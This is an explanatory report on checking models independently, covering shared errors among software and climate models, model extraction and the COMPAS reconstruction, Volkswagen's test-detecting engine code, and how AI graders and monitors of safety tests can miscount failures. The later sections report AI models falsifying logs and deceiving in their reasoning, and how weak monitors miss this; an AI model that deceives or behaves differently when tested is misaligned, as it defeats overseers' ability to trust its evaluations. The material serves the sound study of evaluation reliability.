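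*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes a comparison of nine software packages, each with around 750,000 lines of code, that processed the same data from a survey at sea. A 46-page document fixed every setting for the 14 standard steps. After the first step, which only read the data and converted its format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent, the limit of their arithmetic. By the last step, where geologists start to interpret the results, the spread was around 100 percent. The packages then agreed to only one significant figure, though geologists relied on two or three for some of their conclusions. Hatton warned that the differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

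Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, estimated that disagreement between the packages grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code. An earlier test of a single package on several machines had found agreement to four figures, which ruled out different computers as the cause. Several times, they reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each time the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Many of the faults must have differed between packages, or the comparison would not have exposed them. The faults had gone undetected for some time, although all the companies had quality systems and written testing policies.

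But Hatton and Roberts had no trusted program to compare against, as Knight and Leveson had in their 28th version, so they could not have detected a mistake common to all nine packages. They also could not safely have taken the majority's answer as correct, because the results fell into clusters and the package furthest from the others changed from step to step. Even so, Hatton urged scientists to check any computed result against at least one independent program. He accepted that programs could agree and still be wrong, as Knight and Leveson had shown, but thought the check was a considerable improvement on just sharing code.

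### Models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often share code. Research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and other scientists often average the results, weighting each model equally. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) detected many of the relationships between models from the patterns of temperature or rainfall the models simulated. Models resembled each other if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

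In *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) examined the project's fifth round. They found that most of its models were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some had also exchanged ideas and code with other models. The new models matched observations better than the old ones, and the poorest models were no longer included. Agreement among the new models is hard to interpret, because models become more alike if they are all getting closer to the truth, but also if their developers copy from each other.

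The number of models in such a collection can therefore be misleading. Suppose that *n* models are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average of a smaller number of unrelated models:

effective number of models = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. The table gives other cases.

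| Number of models | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many models there are, the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the models' errors. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 give the same effective number as five with a correlation of 0.5, so a review body that can add one more model should look for one that differs from the rest. Measuring *r* is difficult because it requires cases where the right answer is known, and nobody yet knows what the climate of 2100 will be. Errors in simulating the past can be used instead, but models that err differently about the past may still share a mistake about the future.

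Researchers can give related models less weight instead of estimating *r*. *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell) proposed a way to limit the effect of duplicated code on the combined results. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models, which fall into 12 main families. It found that statistical dependence was worse in CMIP's sixth round than in its fifth, partly because single models had contributed more runs. According to *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023), Kuma and colleagues also suggested using the family trees to correct for shared code.

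If three related models predict 5 degrees of warming and an unrelated one predicts 3, the plain average is 4.5 degrees. Giving each family equal weight lowers the average to 4. Weighting by family is fairer if the three models agree only because they share code. It may be a mistake if their developers all adopted the same component because it was the most accurate. A family tree also misses the link between models whose developers wrote new code from the same scientific papers.

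### What a review body can control

Teams can share much more than code, and a review body has more control over some of these links than others.

| What the teams share | Example | What a review body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hurricane modellers all depend on the same short record of severe storms | Pay for new measurements where possible, though nobody can measure storms that never happened |
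| Textbooks and training | Students at two universities made the same errors in geometry | Very little, except to recruit from another field or insist on a different method |
| Specification | An ambiguous rule about angles tripped up some of the AI-written programs | Have two people write specifications separately, and compare them before programming starts |
| Libraries and code | Climate models have components in common | Ask for a list of shared components, and forbid those that matter most |
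| Staff | Someone who moves between teams brings the same assumptions to both | Exclude anyone who worked on the original model |
| Tuning to each other | The NRC adjusted its SPAR models after comparing them with plant owners' models | Record both teams' results before either sees the other's |

Recording the results first probably has the fewest drawbacks of these measures. Excluding staff can have more serious ones, because it shuts out people who know things missing from the records, as happened with the moisture data at Yucca Mountain.

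Shared training is the hardest connection between teams to remove, because a review body can make two teams work in separate buildings but can't change how they were educated. AI models trained on much the same text present a similar problem, including when developers use one to grade another. A review body has more influence over the choice of method. It could ask one team to simulate a process in detail and the other to estimate the result directly from measurements, so that cases that are hard for one team are less likely to be hard for the other.

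*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also leave the versions with less diverse faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that this could happen because compilers and tests tend to catch one programmer's slips but miss misunderstandings that many programmers share. Test designers may have the same misunderstanding and never think to test for it. A review body should therefore have someone outside both teams choose some of the test cases, and should include cases where a measurement or an exact solution supplies the answer.

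## How much of a model can be recovered from its outputs?

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know what a particular model does, but its owner won't release the equations or the code. The reviewer may still be able to query the model by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. If not, there may be a file of past outputs, such as the risk scores that a county gave to thousands of defendants. An independent reconstruction can start from either. How much of the model it recovers depends mostly on how simple the model is and whether the reviewer knows all of its inputs.

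### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a common statistical model that turns several inputs into a probability, for example that a borrower will default. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the formula is:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The reviewer wants the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b*. Dividing the probability *p* by 1 − *p* and taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds, which equal *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Each query therefore supplies one simple equation, and three queries are enough to find three unknowns:

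| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | *b* = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 |

The reviewer can now calculate the model's answer to any input, including untried ones. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover a logistic regression with *d* inputs. In the table, (2, 0) would have been an unsuitable last query because it would have confirmed *w*₁ and revealed nothing about *w*₂.

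Tramèr and colleagues were studying model theft, but a reviewer could use the same method. They tested it on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, which offered customers' models online. Copying one logistic regression took 650 queries and 70 seconds. They also copied decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions and have no equation to solve. BigML returned a confidence value with each answer, and the team used those values to tell which path each input had taken through the tree. Copying one tree took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. The copies matched the originals on every input tested.

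These services made the work easier by returning precise probabilities. When a model returned only its final prediction, such as "default" or "no default", the team needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model.

Neural networks are much harder to copy, even when they are small. *The Challenges in SDN/ML Based Network Security* (2018) gives an average of 54,100 queries to copy a network with 20 hidden nodes (the units between its inputs and its output). Large AI models have billions of parameters or more, and a reviewer would need at least one returned number for each. The equations are also too interdependent to solve one at a time, as was done in the table. Many large models return only text, which carries less information than a list of probabilities.

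Researchers who work with large models therefore often ask a narrower question, such as whether one language model was trained on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. *Poster* (2026) describes a test for this. An auditor collects the known model's reasoning on a set of questions, then examines the suspect model's word probabilities or, if those are unavailable, its text. The test gives a yes or no answer with a measure of statistical confidence. It requires the known model's owner to find the relevant queries in its logs, and a safety reviewer couldn't use it to learn how either model behaves on other questions.

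### Training an imitation

Reviewers who have only past outputs cannot choose their queries. If they know the form of the equation, they can fit it by searching for the weights that bring its answers closest to the recorded scores. If they don't know the form, they can train a simpler model to imitate the scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so a reader can plot each curve to see how that input affects the score.

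Researchers first tried imitating a formula they already knew, which scored how likely it was that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. The formula gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the person's clothing. The researchers used it to score 126,457 stops, then trained a second model to predict those scores from 40 possible inputs. The second model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs a weight of zero.

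A harder test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 pieces of information about each person and said the score used eight of them. The imitation relied on the same eight and gave no importance to the others, which included race and sex.

The team had less success with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Their imitation was typically wrong by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a more flexible type of model did no better. The amount of training data made little difference. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 raised it to 2.1.

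This pattern suggested that some inputs were missing. To check, the team trained a second model to predict who had actually reoffended. If a missing input affected both the score and reoffending, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the two models' errors had a weak but detectable correlation of a little over 0.1. For the other three scores the team studied, including one from the online lender Lending Club, the correlation was close to zero.

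### The dispute over COMPAS

The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. In 2016, ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, partly because race still seemed to affect the score after its analysts adjusted for age, sex and criminal history.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, thought that both ProPublica's method and the imitation were unsafe with so many inputs missing. Suppose that young defendants are more often unemployed, and the data leave out the questions about work. A model fitted to those data will treat the effect of unemployment as an effect of age. Rudin and colleagues instead started from an equation in the guide that the maker, Northpointe, provides for practitioners:

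violence score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide did not give the weights, or say how questionnaire answers became the last three terms. Northpointe also had a general score for any kind of reoffending. Rudin and colleagues could calculate only some of the questionnaire items behind the two scores:

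| Part of the score | Used in | Items available |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General score | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence score | 3 of 5 |
| History of violence | Violence score | 8 of 9 |
| Vocation and education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General score | 0 of 10 |

They worked around the gaps by looking at the lowest scores. In the equation, only the two age terms can lower the score. Among people of the same age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with no other risk factors whose first arrest was the current one. That person's score shows the effect of age alone. If the equation was right, a plot of the lowest score at each age would be a straight line.

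The lowest COMPAS violence score at each age fell along a curve, by about 0.205 a year up to age 22, then by 0.070 a year until 35, 0.040 until 48, and 0.025 after that. ProPublica's analysis had assumed a form for the effect of age that did not match this curve, so Rudin and colleagues concluded that its finding about race was invalid. They also acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the reconstruction.

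Two Northpointe staff members, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied for the company. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as saying that the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. They said the guide was for practitioners and that mathematical transformations of the inputs were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation, and that reporters and practitioners could easily read it the same way they had. In the quoted passages, Jackson and Mendoza do not deny the curve, and a transformation of age would produce one, so the reconstruction was probably right on this point.

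Northpointe's other objection was more serious. Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history, but they had counted charges, and Northpointe said that COMPAS counted arrests. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, the pattern was somewhat clearer. Part of what had looked like a feature of COMPAS may have come from counting charges instead of arrests.

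The two sides described the size of the model differently. Rudin and colleagues had called it a model based on 137 variables. An earlier study had used the same figure, and equivant (Northpointe's newer trading name) replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment had "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 measured a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of variables in the violence score at up to 26. The company may have been counting groups of questions where Rudin and colleagues counted individual questions.

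Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS had full access to its logic and scoring, but an agency's access does not help a defendant. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was refused parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he had no way to run the calculation with the correct answer.

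### Two formulas that fit the same data

A model is identifiable if the available observations single it out, and not identifiable if they also fit other models that behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that a reviewer has scores only for people whose first arrest was their current one, and is considering two formulas:

- Formula A: 10 − 0.05 × age − 0.05 × age at first arrest
- Formula B: 10 − 0.1 × age

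Everyone in the file is a first-time arrestee, so age and age at first arrest are the same number and the formulas always agree. Both give a 40-year-old first-time arrestee a score of 6. But for a 40-year-old first arrested at 18, formula A gives 7.1 and formula B still gives 6. A single query about someone with an earlier arrest would therefore help the reviewer choose between the formulas, while adding any number of first-time arrestees to the file would not.

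The lowest COMPAS scores present the same problem. They belong to people who were first arrested at their current age, so they show the combined effect of both age terms. Rudin and colleagues looked separately for an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one, but the scores they used for that search also depended on the missing questions.

The role of race was even harder to determine. After subtracting the effect of age from the general score, Rudin and colleagues trained several models to predict what was left. Their best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it. They took this to mean that COMPAS probably depended on race only weakly, beyond its links with age and criminal history. A more cautious conclusion would be that the data could not show whether COMPAS used race, since models with and without it fitted almost equally well. They also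 mention an analysis that suits this situation better, in which Fisher and others considered all the models that approximated COMPAS well and found which relied on race most and least. A reviewer who reports that range shows how much uncertainty about race remains.

Some ambiguities of this kind don't matter. If someone swaps two hidden nodes in a neural network, along with their connections, the list of parameters changes but every output stays the same. A reviewer who cares only about the network's behaviour can ignore the difference.

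### What the code of a DNA program revealed

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. The program calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a suspect contributed to the mixture divided by its probability if someone else did instead. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect. The laboratory had used the tool in more than 1,300 cases by 2017, when a federal judge lifted an order that had kept the program's code confidential.

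Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, studied the released code and found that the program sometimes dropped part of the data, which nobody had disclosed. It did so in 104 of 439 samples (23.7 percent), skewing the results towards falsely including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

Dropping data can change which side the evidence favours, as a simplified example shows. The program examined several locations on the DNA, and the overall ratio is the product of the ratios for each location. Suppose that three locations give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.01. Their product is 0.5, which slightly favours the suspect. If the program drops the third location, the product becomes 50, and the same sample counts against the suspect.

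Someone who saw only the final 50 would have no reason to doubt it. The behaviour wasn't rare, and a test on a few dozen samples would almost certainly have triggered it, but the tester would also have needed to know the correct ratio. Reviewers with the code could see the rule and then count how often it applied.

Two members of the team worked for the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants. But the code is public, so anyone who doubts the finding can check it. The 23.7 percent figure describes the samples in the study and does not show how many verdicts would have been different.

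### Rare behaviour

With a reliable reference answer for every input, a tester can recognise any error that occurs during the test, but may never trigger a rare one. If a model goes wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* random trials all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest error rate that is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a test that found nothing:

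largest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Random trials without a discrepancy | Largest plausible error rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 random inputs to estimate how often their copies disagreed with the originals. A copy that matched the original on all of them could still disagree on about 3 in every 10,000 inputs. This matters less for a logistic regression, because someone who knows the form of the equation and has solved for its weights also knows how it behaves on untested inputs. A reviewer who has only trained an imitation doesn't know this. If the original contains a special rule for a kind of case that never came up, the imitation will not include it.

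The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs spread evenly across the whole input range. Low disagreement on one kind of input does not guarantee low disagreement on the other.

### The Volkswagen software

Volkswagen's diesel cars exceeded American pollution limits in most ordinary driving but passed the official tests, in which a laboratory ran the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds and measured its exhaust. The tests were far from a random sample of driving, and Contag, Li and colleagues argue in *How They Did It* that a standardised test of a black box gave manufacturers an opportunity to cheat.

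Regulators used manufacturers' disclosures as well as exhaust measurements. According to the ICCT (2016), an independent transport research organisation, US rules required manufacturers to list every device that altered a car's emission controls, justify it and state the conditions it sensed. Volkswagen's applications left out the software that detected when a car was being tested.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests in which one Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company at first blamed technical problems, and admitted the deception only in September 2015. Contag and colleagues later examined the engine software and found that it compared the distance the car had travelled over time with the pattern expected in the official tests. The engine ran in a cleaner mode while the two matched, and switched to the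 mode for normal driving when they diverged. The team then wrote a program to search about 900 versions of engine software, and found possible cheating devices in more than 400.

Better tests can reveal a lot about a car's emission controls, although UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* quotes one of the team, Kirill Levchenko, as saying that testing cars on rollers is "just not enough anymore". ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by vehicle testing alone, which its developers tried on two Mercedes-Benz cars. A tester who changes one part of the official schedule at a time can identify which change raises emissions.

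But high emissions on the road do not prove cheating. According to the University of Michigan, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving after the scandal, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. The manufacturers did not hide the devices responsible. They claimed an exemption that the law allows in some conditions, such as when an engine is under heavy strain. To judge that claim, a regulator must know exactly when the software reduces the emission controls and why the manufacturer designed it that way. The regulator can find the first in the code and should find the second in the required justification.

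Contag and colleagues could find the test-detection rule because engineers had written it as explicit comparisons. A neural network learns its behaviour during training and stores it across its parameters, so a reviewer who has every parameter may still find no readable rule.

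## Can outsiders check the models that grade AI safety tests?

Testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour can produce thousands of long conversations, too many for the developer's staff to read. Developers therefore often use a second AI model to read them and count the failures. Like other neural networks, this second model may contain no readable rule for a reviewer to check.

An internal evaluation model is any model that an AI developer uses to reach its own safety findings. These models include graders, which score how an AI system behaves in a test. Statistical measures turn many scores into a single figure, such as the length of task that a system can complete. Risk models combine such figures with assumptions about safeguards and misuse to estimate how dangerous a release would be. Errors in the graders' scores can therefore affect both the statistical measures and the risk models.

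### From transcript to reported rate

Grading starts with a transcript, the full record of one test, including the messages, any tools the AI system used and sometimes its written reasoning. The developer gives the transcript to the grader with instructions that describe the behaviour to look for and the scoring scale. The grader returns a score, and the developer counts every transcript at or above a threshold as a failure. If the threshold is 7 out of 10 and 300 of 10,000 transcripts reach it, the reported failure rate is 3 percent. The developer can change that rate by rewriting the instructions or moving the threshold, without changing the system being tested.

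*Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses AI models to run and grade safety tests on a large scale. Its staff wrote about 1,150 scenarios, and each model being tested goes through 2,300 sessions based on them. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of tool calls, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. The result therefore depends on two AI models besides the one being tested, and the judge can't flag a bad behaviour that the investigator never provokes.

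The wording of a scenario can matter as much as the grader. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, of whether OpenAI's GPT-5 would falsify a log. The deception rate was 3.4 percent when the instructions gave the model a mildly worded goal and 21 percent when the goal was strongly worded. Someone repeating the test without the exact wording could therefore be wrong by a factor of six, even with the same grader.

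### What developers publish

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to run the test again. For most tests, it required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which the AI system carries out tasks, it also required details of the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and limits. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5 percent of results.

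Developers and outsiders had both reported results for 180 combinations of a model and an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0 percent of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 percent for the outsiders' entries. The project gathered its data from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so it may have missed settings that a developer published elsewhere.

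These settings are also only a minimum. A developer could report all of them without explaining the grading, because they describe how the tested model was run but not the grader's version, instructions or threshold.

For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold. So few settings were recorded that a reader would struggle to find out why the scores differed.

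When only one party reports a result, that party is often an outsider. Results reported only by the developer were rarest for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 percent. That figure offers limited reassurance because the project covers public benchmarks, and developers also rely on private tests such as Anthropic's audit, which nobody else can repeat without the scenarios.

The gaps are also visible for individual models. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short reporting form and included completed forms for three AI models. On the form for Qwen3-4B-Base, the sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments were blank. The form for a version of OLMo 2 listed a safety score of 80.6 with no explanation of what it measured.

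Some developers have released parts of their testing systems. OpenAI published data and code for tests of whether a reader of an AI model's reasoning could detect misbehaviour, though some of the tests depend on private or restricted data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* provides an open-source replication of an agent that builds and runs behavioural tests. Outsiders can use it to run similar tests but cannot confirm that the company's internal version gives the same scores.

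### Checking a grader by hand

A reviewer who can obtain the transcripts can measure how often the grader is wrong without understanding how it works. The reviewer needs a random sample that includes transcripts the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because flagged transcripts alone would reveal false alarms but no missed failures.

At least two people then label each transcript as harmful or harmless without seeing the grader's score. They need to agree with each other well before anyone uses their labels to judge the grader, and simple percentages can mislead when harm is rare. Suppose that two people each call 50 of 1,000 transcripts harmful, and agree on 960 of the 1,000. That is 96 percent agreement, but they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance alone. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

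kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 here, or about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One person called 50 transcripts harmful, and the other agreed on only 30 of them. When people's labels differ this much, the definition of harm needs to be improved before anyone works on the grader.

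Once the labellers have settled their disagreements, the reviewer calculates two figures. Sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it passes. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

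corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it also applies to medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of hand labels.

Suppose that a grader flags 3 percent of transcripts, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The corrected rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3 percent. In a test with 10,000 transcripts, the numbers would be:

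| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 103 | 197 | 300 |

Almost two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The grader wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in 50, but there are so many harmless transcripts that these mistakes outnumber its correct flags. The reported rate of harm is therefore more than twice the true one. With these error rates, the grader overstates any true rate below about 9 percent and understates any rate above it.

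When harm is rare, the answer depends heavily on the specificity. The next table keeps the observed rate at 3 percent and the sensitivity at 80 percent.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0 |
| 97.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 2.5% |

If the grader's specificity (the share of harmless transcripts it leaves unflagged) is 97 percent, false alarms alone could account for every flag. Reviewers need about 3,000 labelled harmless transcripts to estimate a specificity of about 98 percent to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. Even then, the true rate of harmful transcripts could be between 0.6 and 1.9 percent.

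A random sample of that size would contain only about 40 harmful transcripts, enough to estimate the sensitivity to within about 13 percentage points. This uncertainty matters less, because the corrected rate would be 1.5 percent at a sensitivity of 67 percent and 1.1 percent at 93 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing the mix of further cases that would reduce the uncertainty most. By their formula, the best mix in this example is about 27 harmless transcripts for each harmful one.

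Researchers can also create harmful cases by training a bad behaviour into a test model, then check whether the testing system finds it. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found seven of ten such behaviours. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

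### When the correction fails

Neither the formula nor any other correction can estimate the true failure rate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing.

Reviewers can still set an upper limit on how common harm is if they know the grader's sensitivity. For a test of *n* transcripts with no flags, the usual limit of 3 ÷ *n* becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × sensitivity). If a grader flags none of 1,000 transcripts, the limit is about 0.4 percent at 80 percent sensitivity and 1.5 percent at 20 percent. But this assumes the grader has some chance of detecting every kind of harm. If it never flags one kind, any amount of that harm could be present.

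Small labelled samples also make the correction uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when an AI judge compared points made by different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, giving a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. The researchers applied these figures to 65,704 pairs and set the corrected rate to zero wherever the observed rate was below 3.2 percent. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could be from about 91 to 99 percent, so the proper cut-off could be from about 1 to 9 percent. The paper's confidence intervals include this uncertainty, but the corrected rates alone do not show it.

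Developers sometimes publish slightly different accuracy measures from the ones the formula uses. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI used a monitor to read its models' reasoning and found deception in about 4.8 percent of responses from o3 and 2.1 percent from the newer GPT-5-thinking. The monitor had a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 84 percent and a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 81 percent.

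Precision depends on how common deception was in the labelled sample. The published figures imply a specificity of about 99 percent if 5 percent of that sample was deceptive, but only about 80 percent if half of it was. In the second case, the formula would give negative rates for both models, which would suggest that the monitor's error rates on the labelled sample did not hold for ordinary responses. An outsider needs to know what share of the sample was deceptive to know which case applies.

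Comparing two AI models is harder still, because a grader's error rates can differ between them. Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave 1.28 percent of the time, but the grader's specificity is 98 percent for the old model and 99 percent for the new one, perhaps because the new one writes more clearly. The grader flags 3 percent of the old model's transcripts and 2 percent of the new one's. A developer who reuses the old error rates will calculate that misbehaviour has fallen from 1.28 percent to almost zero, even though it has not changed.

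Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences than this. He had AI judges mark the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to hard exam questions. He measured each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so a score of 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about 11 times as large. In one comparison, reusing the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

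Another method starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample, and uses the grader only to adjust it:

corrected rate = hand-labelled rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate on all transcripts − grader's rate on sample)

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was more stable than the Rogan and Gladen formula, but it generally needs fresh labels for each AI model. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind become biased when the labelled sample differs from the full test, while their own stays accurate as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Both methods become unreliable mainly when someone reuses old labels to save money. The choice between them matters less if outside reviewers label a random sample of the transcripts behind the reported rate, because the sample then matches the test and the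 error rates belong to the right model.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

A second grader from another company may fail on the same cases as the first, just as separately written programs may share failures. Adding one would probably cost less than labelling 3,000 transcripts by hand.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes in two large collections of AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One collection covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers to choose from. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In the other collection, which covered 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

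Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a firm called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the answer key for marking the other models. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It gave too little credit to more accurate models because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had missed. This is a problem for safety testing, where a developer may have to grade its newest model with an older one.

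A weaker model may resemble the judge more closely, so it helps to separate similarity from skill. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) did so using nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions. It measured similarity as agreement beyond what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show, much as kappa does for human labellers. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model 67 percent correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

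Both studies used models that are now old and exam questions with definite answers. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception is a different task, so the exact figures may not apply to it. Newer models may share more mistakes, since both teams found that errors became more alike as models improved.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would be about as accurate as averaging 1.2 forecasts with unrelated errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

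Developers' own audits are open to the same criticism. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines Anthropic's published report on its tests of that model. It argues that the evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions, because they came largely from the same family of models. It finds some of the report's conclusions too confident but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

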